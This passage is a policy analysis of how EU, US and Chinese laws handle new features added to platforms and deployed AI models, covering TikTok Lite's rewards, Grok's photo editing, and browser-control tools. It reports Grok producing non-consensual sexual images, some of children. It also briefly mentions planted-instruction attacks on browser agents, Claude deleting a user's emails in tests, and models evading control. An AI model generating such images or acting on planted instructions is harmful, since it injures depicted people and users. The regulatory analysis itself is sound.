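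A platform must assess the risks when the rules first apply to it and at least once a year after that. It must also do so before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks, according to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), as reproduced by the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA). PPC Land's *Systemic risk* adds that the platform must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it has found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. An independent organisation audits its compliance every year.

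The platform first judges whether a feature is likely to have a critical impact. Article 34 gives it no numerical threshold or checklist, whereas a nuclear operator making the same kind of judgement has eight criteria to work through. The European Commission has summarised the duty without the word "critical", as covering any new function likely to have an impact on the risks. On that reading, a great many routine updates would need an assessment.

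The rule only partly "turns a product launch into a regulatory event", as PPC Land puts it. The Commission expects to receive the report before the launch, but it has no duty to answer, and the platform can launch the next day. Of the four ways of treating a later change, Article 34 is closest to notification, except that the company must assess the feature before it notifies. Afterwards, the Commission can suspend the feature while it investigates, accept binding promises from the company, or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

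### TikTok Lite's rewards

TikTok Lite is a version of the TikTok app that uses less memory and works better on slow connections. In France and Spain it came with a "Task and Reward Program". Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and exchanged the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators. Peoples Gazette (2024) reported that users could watch for at most an hour a day and earn about $1.06. DW dates the launch to March 2024, while the Commission dates it to April.

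Nearly everything that mattered in the case happened within a week of the Commission's first request.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since first request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 April | The Commission asks for the risk assessment within 24 hours | 0 |
| 18 April | TikTok misses the deadline | 1 |
| 22 April | The Commission opens formal proceedings and says it intends to suspend the rewards | 5 |
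| 23 April | TikTok submits an assessment | 6 |
| 24 April | TikTok announces that it is suspending the rewards itself | 7 |
| 5 August | The Commission makes a permanent withdrawal binding | 110 |

TikTok should have finished the assessment before the launch, so the Commission was asking only for a copy. A deadline of 24 hours was reasonable for that, though it would have been too short for writing a new assessment. When TikTok didn't send a copy, the Commission had evidence of a breach without having to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone. In its announcement of 22 April, reproduced in CDE Almería's *European commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* (2024), the Commission treats the missing report as grounds both for suspecting an infringement and for threatening a suspension.

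The suspension would have lasted 60 days and the Commission could have renewed it, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok lambasted for second time by EU*. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, said he would impose it unless he received "irrefutable proof that it is safe". That is a higher standard than the FDA applied to Fibresolve. By this point TikTok had to satisfy the regulator to keep the feature, much as a company seeking prior approval must do to launch one, except that people were already using it.

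TikTok said it was disappointed and pointed out that the rewards were closed to under-18s and that it limited daily video-watching tasks (The Next Web, 2024). It met the second deadline, according to DW's *TikTok meets EU deadline over reward-to-watch feature* (2024), and suspended the programme the next day for an initial 60 days. The suspension applied immediately to new users and by 1 May to existing users in France and Spain, and TikTok paused the launch in other EU countries, according to a Commission statement carried by IEU Monitoring (2024).

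In August TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The second promise stops TikTok from bringing the scheme back under another name, which a list of forbidden features would not do. Breaking either promise would breach the Act. According to *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), this was the first case the Commission had closed under the Act, 105 days after opening it. The community television station in Leamington had waited seven weeks longer than that for permission to add its subchannels.

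### What prior approval would have added for TikTok

Prior approval would have kept the rewards off while the Commission examined them. Users in two countries would have avoided at most about two months of exposure, a modest improvement on what happened.

The danger was easy to foresee from a description of the feature, because people paid to watch videos will probably watch more of them. The Commission seems to have had little more than this to go on when it objected. A short test, in which TikTok offered the rewards to only some users for a few weeks and compared viewing times, would have been less useful than the description. The scheme was meant to increase viewing, and a few weeks is too short to find out whether the extra viewing becomes compulsive or damages anyone's mental health.

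Testing the age limit would have been more useful. The Commission suspected that TikTok had no effective way of checking users' ages. If so, a rule excluding under-18s would have had little effect. A reviewer could have tested this in an afternoon by trying to sign up as a 15-year-old, then approved the rewards on condition that the age check worked.

The Commission may also have been wrong about the rewards, since a dollar a day with a one-hour cap might not have hurt many adults. The case ended in a settlement, so the Commission never ruled on whether TikTok had broken Article 34, and the programme did not run long enough for anyone to learn much about its effects. Prior approval has the same weakness, because a regulator that refuses a feature gets no evidence about whether the refusal was right.

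Timing seems to have mattered a good deal. The Commission had opened a broader case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, which covered the addictive design of the main app, but it issued preliminary findings on that design only on 6 February 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission objected to the endless feed of videos and suggested that TikTok change it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them by every available means. It had given up the rewards in a week, but they were a recent extra in two countries, so it had much less to lose than with the endless feed, which is central to the product. This is one of the better arguments for reviewing additions early, either just before or just after launch.

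### How Grok came to undress people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. X has been building it into its platform since 2024, for instance to generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Starting around the end of 2025, X users could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person by supplying the picture and typing what to change.

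Users asked Grok to remove women's clothes or replace them with bikinis. Such images began circulating within days of the feature's release, and their number rose sharply around New Year's Eve, according to European Newsroom. Some showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes suffering physical harm.

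Estimates of the scale vary widely. Eunews (2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-governmental organisation, for 3 million sexually explicit images, as well as 20,000 of children. Vergnolle links to the same organisation for at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. European Newsroom cites CNN for at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January. The largest and smallest figures can't measure the same thing, because 3 million images would average 100,000 a day even over a whole month. CNN's number probably covers a sample or a shorter period.

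The categories are uncertain too. A bikini edit may count as sexualised without being explicit, and the Commission says only that some of the content "may amount to" child sexual abuse material. But even the lowest figure is far too high to be explained by a rare malfunction.

X responded with restrictions. The Commission said it would take note of new measures, according to European Newsroom, and a worldwide outcry eventually forced X to block Grok from undressing real people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Such restrictions can stop new images, but they don't remove copies that people have already saved or shared, just as restricting a browser tool doesn't recall messages it has already sent. TikTok's rewards, by contrast, ended when TikTok switched them off.

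### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January 2026. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is taking part because it is X's national supervisor.

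On the same day, the Commission extended an older case against X to cover how the platform recommends posts, including its recent switch to a system based on Grok, The Brussels Times reported in *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. Users might not notice such a switch. A rule that covered only new modes and tools would probably miss it, although it could change what millions of people see.

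Vergnolle still treated the investigation as undecided on 3 December 2026, 311 days after it began and almost three times as long as the whole TikTok Lite case. The delay is surprising in one respect, because it should be easy to establish whether X sent a report before launch. That took a few days in TikTok's case. Other questions are harder, including what counts as a critical impact and whether X's safeguards were adequate. Vergnolle also says that the American government is putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the Act less strictly.

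A regulator that had to approve features before launch could face the same pressure, and might approve a feature because of it. But if the regulator delayed its decision, the feature would stay off, whereas under Article 34 it stays available unless the company withdraws it or the Commission orders a suspension.

### Why X's own assessments missed Grok

X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that its controls were managing it, and rated the material's spread on the platform a "low risk item". Across the reports, X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. Vergnolle argues that this narrow view affected how X assessed and managed the risk of child sexual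 abuse material.

X could leave Grok out of its report because each platform decides what its report covers. Grok comes in three variants, and a company might argue that a chatbot available elsewhere is a separate product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", both of which Article 34 covers. This seems right for a function that people use inside X and whose results appear there. The Commission could settle the question with a ruling.

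A licence for the chatbot service would avoid this argument, because the company could not leave the licensed product out of its own application. It would also cover services that the Digital Services Act does not. The Act can deal with Grok because Grok is built into a very large platform, but it does not cover independent undressing apps, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out.

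X may also have had too few people to do a serious assessment. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the final quarter of that year, an estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month. Plaintiffs suing over the images allege that the company failed to put in place "industry-standard guardrails". If the staffing figure is roughly right, a duty to file a convincing application might by itself have delayed the launch, because such a small team would have needed time to write one.

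### Whether a reviewer would have caught it

A competent reviewer could have predicted the misuse from a one-sentence description of the function. People had been using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent for years before X added it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) cites research that up to 95% of deepfakes online are pornographic images made without consent and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. On a social network full of photographs, people would use a function that alters any photograph on request in the same way unless something stopped them. Grok's "spicy mode" for explicit content, which a Commission spokesman called "illegal", was a further warning.

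The test would also have been simple, because Grok's users needed only a picture and a few words, whereas prompt-injection attacks on a browser tool take skill to design. A reviewer could have used photographs of consenting adults, asked Grok in 50 different ways to undress them, and counted how often it complied. Testing for sexual images of children is legally riskier, because making them is a crime in many places, but a reviewer could have learned a lot by checking whether Grok refused to make milder changes to a picture of a clothed child.

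A small public trial would also have revealed the problem, even if nobody had been looking for it. If the Center's figures are about right, roughly one in 130 of the sexual images showed a child, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one image of a child.

Grok is therefore a much stronger argument for prior approval than TikTok Lite. The danger was obvious, and a day of testing would have confirmed it. The harm was serious and partly irreversible, and it spread faster than a regulator could open a case. Even a two-week review would have been justified, although it would have delayed people who wanted to make harmless edits to their photographs.

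Prior approval might still have failed, because X might not have recognised that it needed approval. Grok could already generate images, so X might have classed editing as an improvement to an existing mode, much as Boeing did with MCAS. To prevent this, a rule would have to name the function, for example by requiring approval before a service can alter pictures of identifiable people.

Prior approval would also have worked only if X had obeyed the rule. X seems not to have assessed Grok under Article 34, although the Commission has yet to rule on this, and a company willing to skip an assessment might also skip an application, as TSN did when it added its second feed. But prior approval would make the breach easier to prove. The regulator would need to show only that the function was running without permission, and could order X to switch it off that day without arguing about whether its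 impact was critical.

Finally, a test shows only how the filters worked on the day it was run. X could have passed with strict filters and loosened them a month later without changing the editing function. To prevent this, an approval would have needed to set a lasting limit, such as a maximum share of undressing requests that succeed, and let the regulator repeat the test at any time.

### The ban on nudification tools

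The EU also responded with a ban. The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in November 2025, and in mid-January the European Parliament said it would push to add a prohibition on "nudifier" apps. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, considered existing laws sufficient, starting with the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. Parliament's committees nevertheless backed the changes on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, 336 days after the New Year's Eve surge.

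The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the law if making such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban also applies to deployers, meaning people and organisations that use a system outside personal, non-professional activity, but only if they use it to make such material. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

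The second situation fits Grok closely. The law also lists "user-facing functionalities" among the features that can make the outcome foreseeable. A new editing button can therefore put a system in breach even if the model stays the same. Nobody has to decide whether the button amounts to a new mode or, as under the AI Act's rules on modified models, whether the change is large enough to matter. The same is true of loosened filters. A prior approval requirement would be hard to apply to either change unless its conditions were very well written.

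The law does not require a provider to show its safeguards to anyone before launch. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' explanations, lists measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and letting people report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. To be confident of complying, a provider would have to run roughly the test that a reviewer would have run on Grok.

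The ban also covers less than people complained about. It excludes realistic, partly nude images of adults that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the bikini edits, which were among the first things people complained about, may therefore fall outside it. A regulator deciding whether to approve the editing function could have refused to allow these edits anyway, or made preventing them a condition of approval. That flexibility is valuable when a feature causes harm that lawmakers have not yet defined, but it also gives officials considerable power over lawful images.

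Enforcement falls mainly to national authorities. In the last week of November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reported. The Commission is asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep the banned apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A developer that adds image editing to a chatbot before then will have to decide for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

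## Frontier AI laws: which changes to a deployed model trigger a duty

Laws written specifically for frontier AI mostly regulate the model, whereas the EU's nudification ban can apply to a single new button. Several of these frontier AI laws impose duties when a model already in use undergoes a "substantial modification". None of those covered here explicitly requires a developer to get a regulator's consent before adding a tool to a general chatbot. They differ on whether a tool such as browser control counts as a modification and on how much work the developer must finish before launch.

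### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that bring New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act into line with California's law, including this trigger. She had signed the original act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

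Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but neither defines "substantially modified". On a literal reading, adding browser control is not a substantial modification, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives this reading some support. Its count of a model's computing operations includes those used for fine-tuning and "other material modifications", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of further training. But the act's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", so the drafters knew that the software around a model matters.

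In practice, the developer decides which changes to a deployed model trigger a duty. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks and how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The law would allow one company to write that only retraining counts, and another to write that any new power to act in a user's accounts counts.

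New York can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. This gives companies a reason to write a narrow test for which changes trigger a duty, because a company that promises to report every new tool takes on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer frameworks avoid.

A company can also change its test. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore narrow the test, launch browser control the same day without a report, and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A nuclear operator, by contrast, generally needs the NRC's approval to change its method of analysis.

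New York's Department of Financial Services could fix the problem by declaring that adding any tool able to act in a signed-in account is a substantial modification, since it may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. California's law gives no agency such broad power, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

### What the state reports contain

When a change triggers the duty, the developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. (A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 mentions only "before", but the enacted law allows both.) OpenAI could therefore have published a report on browser control at the same moment it released the feature. Nobody in government has to read the report first, and the public may get no warning.

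The basic report covers the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions, and gives a way to contact the developer. A new voice or image mode would appear under types of output. The report has no entry for tools, so browser control would appear only if the developer mentioned it as an intended use or a restriction. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. They can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

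Another California law has a much broader trigger. Developers must post documentation about their training data whenever they release or substantially modify a generative AI "system or service", according to CalMatters. The law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. Adding browser control almost certainly qualifies, because it changes what the service does. But the developer only has to describe its training data, which adding browser control doesn't necessarily change, so the documentation would reveal nothing about the new tool's dangers.

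Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds it close in structure to the California and New York laws, so it probably treats browser control the same way. The main difference is that Illinois requires developers to use third-party evaluators. California and New York considered this requirement but dropped it, and now ask developers only to disclose whether they used one. An outside evaluator might notice that a company had added five tools without counting any as a modification, but perhaps only after the company had released all five to users.

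### Which dangers the assessments cover

A report on browser control might still omit the dangers that most users would care about. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition also requires that the model contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

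Browser control could conceivably reach that threshold. If criminals planted instructions on a popular website and ten million signed-in assistants each sent the criminals a little over $100, the loss would exceed $1 billion. A developer would have to consider how likely this is, and a court might have to decide whether ten million small thefts count as a single incident. Deleting one user's emails, as Claude did in Anthropic's early tests, would fall far below the threshold.

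Using Grok to undress real people in images would not qualify, however many images users made, because it involves none of the three kinds of conduct. Even if a developer reported such an editing function as a substantial modification, the risk assessments in its report would concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The duty to assess a feature before launch under the EU's Digital Services Act is much better suited to that kind of harm.

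A lower threshold that covered every harm a chatbot can do would probably have made these laws harder to pass and their reports much longer. CSIS find that the strictest state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law. ZwillGen list several duties from California's vetoed SB 1047 that SB 53 left out, among them annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. A regulator that wanted to review browser control would still need a wider definition of harm than any of these states has adopted.

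### The FRONTIER Act's circular definition

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would define a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". Its three examples are letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature. The bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had earlier released a broader draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws.

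The first half of this definition improves on the state laws. It depends on how the developer deploys the model, so a developer could not avoid it by pointing out that the weights are unchanged. Browser control is plainly a new feature, and few people would call it insignificant.

The second half is circular. Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether it must publish a report on browser control. It must if the tool is a substantial modification, which it is if it makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. OpenAI would look in its own framework to learn when an assessment is necessary, but the framework is supposed to describe how OpenAI determines whether a model includes a substantial modification, which is the question it started with. A company whose framework never requires an assessment of a new tool could conclude that no new tool is a substantial modification.

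A court could avoid this circularity by reading "necessitates" objectively, so that a change counts if a careful developer would see that it might raise catastrophic risk. That reading is sensible, but the developer would still have to do some assessment to learn whether it must assess. Boeing got a similar preliminary judgement about MCAS wrong.

The sponsors evidently saw that the definition needed more detail. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to issue criteria for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, including the part about modifications. The criteria could settle most cases if they named particular functions, as the American aircraft law of 2020 does. If they only repeated that a change must be significant,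 companies would still not know which changes count.

The duty to publish reports also has no start date of its own, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, up to six months before the criteria were due. A developer that guessed wrong before then could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. The bill excuses reasonable, good-faith statements that turn out to be false, but not a failure to publish.

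The bill also has a smaller drafting problem. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and any "other substantial modification" towards the 10²⁶ threshold. In that passage the phrase must mean further training, since adding a browser to a model uses no training computation. New York's act avoids the confusion by using "material" instead of "substantial" in its definition.

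### What federal officials could do about a new tool

The federal report, like the state ones, would be due before or at deployment, and no official would have to approve it. The developer would have to describe the modification itself, which New York does not require.

The bill does have a requirement that resembles a licence, since a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The company must renew it every year and whenever ownership of a model or any of those details changes, so adding browser control would not require a new one. New York's act has a similar registration, renewed every two years. According to CSIS, OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models in 2023, but neither text goes further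 towards licensing than these filings.

A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. The organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard allows a new tool to add some risk if it is useful enough, a trade-off that the FDA's change plans mostly avoid. However, the organisation would have to report only once every six months. Unless it chose to report more often, a tool launched the day after one report could be in use for half a year before the next.

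The strongest power is an emergency order. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order to a hearing officer after the model's launch, whereas a licence requires the company to persuade the regulator before launch.

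The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors cite SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the kind of laws they mean. If Congress passed the bill, New York's financial regulator would probably be unable to write a definition that covers new tools.

The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and House leaders referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses.

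### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act treats high-risk systems and general-purpose models differently. For a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment (its check that the system meets the law's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed it for.

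Suppose a company sells a recruiting chatbot that reads only the CVs applicants submit, and has assessed it on that basis. The company then adds a browser so that the chatbot can look up applicants on social media. This would probably be a substantial modification, because the first assessment did not foresee it and it could make the results less accurate or harder for a person to check. The company would have to complete a new conformity assessment before offering the new version. Companies assess recruiting software themselves, so no official would have to approve the launch. If the company had included the browser in its first assessment, it would not need a new one. This exception for planned changes resembles the FDA's plans for medical software.

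These high-risk duties do not apply yet, and they mostly do not cover ordinary chatbots. The rules for general-purpose models matter more for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, can pose systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. Providers of such models must assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

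Under the code, a company writes a model report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Browser control fits two of the code's examples, which are a material change in what the model can do because of further training or access to additional tools, and a material change in how the model is built into other systems.

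The code is also stricter about timing than the American laws. When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment, put the safeguards in place and complete the report before it makes the change available. It then has five business days to give the updated report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the office may see the report only after the launch. Still, the code has the clearest rule in any of these texts that a new tool can require new work before release.

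Much depends on how the company interprets "materially", since it is the first to apply the word. But the code's test is harder to abuse than California's, because the company must describe in advance what would undermine its own argument. If its first report for a model assumed that the model could only converse, the company could hardly claim later that controlling a signed-in browser changed nothing important. If the report assumed from the start that the model would have every kind of tool, browser control might need no update, which would be reasonable if the company had tested the model with such tools. Williams and colleagues proposed a similar approach for companies that modify another developer's model, in which the safety case leaves room for later gains.

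The European rules also cover more kinds of harm. CSIS notes that they include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the American laws concentrate on mass casualties and very large losses.

### China's assessments for new functions

Chinese rules are the most explicit about new functions. Under provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018, an online service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must undergo a security assessment when it launches or adds a relevant function. The phrase covers forums, messaging groups, short-video apps and other services through which people can express views or organise. The provider can carry out the assessment itself, but must submit the report to the authorities before the function goes live. Officials must review the report. They may also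 order the provider to redo a poor one and inspect the service in person. The provisions do not require the provider to wait for the outcome of the review.

This goes further than the EU's duty under the Digital Services Act, because officials must at least read what they receive. It also has a quite different purpose from the American laws. The Chinese authorities worry about what people might say or organise online, so a browser that can post to social media would concern them more than one that fills in expense claims.

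Later rules, in force since January 2023, cover "deep synthesis", meaning AI that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. A provider that develops a new function with public opinion attributes must have it assessed. A company that supplies models or other tools able to generate or edit faces, voices and other biometric information must have those assessed too. This second duty depends on what the tool can do, so nobody has to judge how significant a change is. It would very probably have covered Grok's photo editing.

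The CAC's December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI companions use the same approach. They required a provider to carry out an assessment when it launched a companion service or added related functions, when new technology caused major changes in the service, and when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The user threshold is useful because a harmless experiment can become risky once many people depend on it, even if the product stays the same. A new voice would probably count as a related function, but a browser might not, unless the companion used it to keep up the relationship, for instance by messaging the user on other apps.

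Chinese practice is stricter than these texts for a service's first release. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must generally register it with the CAC, and companies wait for that registration before opening the service, which makes it something like prior approval. When a developer later adds a function, it mainly has to assess and report the change. The rules on registering algorithms give a provider ten working days after a change to update its registered details.

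### Adding browser control under each text

The table applies these texts to a large developer that adds browser control to a public chatbot without changing the model's weights.

| Text | Does browser control count? | What the developer must do | What must happen before launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Only if the developer's own test covers it | Publish a transparency report | Nothing, since the report may appear at launch |
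| California, training-data law | Almost certainly | Post documentation on training data | The developer posts it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, unless the regulator writes a definition | Publish a transparency report | Nothing, since the report may appear at launch |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably publish a report | Probably nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if it makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary | Publish a report describing the change and any assessment | Nothing, since the report may appear at launch |
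| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | No for a general chatbot, probably yes for a recruiting tool | Repeat the conformity assessment | The developer finishes it |
| EU code of practice | Probably | Assess the risks again and update the model report | The developer finishes both |
| China, 2018 and 2023 rules | Probably, if the browser can post to public sites | Carry out a security assessment | The developer submits the report |

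OpenAI could have launched its control of Chrome tabs on 15 October 2026 under any of these texts, provided it had completed its own paperwork in time. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI would not have prevented the launch either, because the order relies on companies voluntarily giving the government access.

The results would be different for a smaller company that connected OpenAI's model to its own browser. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's act does not cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models, and the FRONTIER Act also applies only to companies that train frontier models. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Adding a browser requires no training, so it falls below that threshold.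 Williams and colleagues report that the AI Office expects very few companies that modify others' models to have duties. The Chinese rules are broader because they apply to whoever offers the service to the public.

### Early evidence on compliance

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and little is known about how companies apply its test for modified models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to generate evidence: companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. The report treats several basic choices as still open in November 2026, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. If a framework described its test for modifications in one vague sentence, a regulator would have very little to check.

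Compliance can be hard to check even for a new model, where the duty to publish a report is clear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A dispute about a new tool would be harder to resolve, because the two sides would first have to agree on whether the company had promised to report it.

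OpenAI left the October Chrome change out of its release notes, which suggests that developers will not always announce important tools as prominently as they announce models. The omission is not a sign of a breach, since release notes serve a different purpose and OpenAI may not regard browser control as a substantial modification.

Official statistics may not help much. California is due to begin publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents in 2027, and New York in 2028. The summaries will cover incidents that companies and the public report, such as a loss of control over a model. Neither state has to count tools that developers added and decided not to report.

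## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: the American release reviews of 2026

In June 2026 the US government held back two of the most capable AI models, although no federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the White House's request. Both cases concerned new models rather than new modes or tools for a deployed one, but they are the closest the United States has come to prior approval of frontier AI. They give some idea of how quickly officials can review a model and what they look at.

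### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, give the government early access, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model before everyone else.

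The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do. The partners get it before the public, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

The order includes an express disclaimer that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The president gave up very little by including it because, as Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute. The disclaimer also covers only its own section of the order, so agencies could still use their other powers, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

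The order does not mention changes to a model after its release, which is a gap because new tools can improve a model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. A model that the NSA placed below its threshold in June might cross it in October if it gained a better code runner, and the order does not provide for measuring the model again.

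### Two reviews in four weeks

The two cases overlapped, and on 26 June the government eased one restriction on the same day that OpenAI began to observe another.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches both off | |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI begins a limited preview |
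| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, after 18 days | |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | |
| 8 July | | Axios reports clearance for a broad launch, 12 days into the preview |
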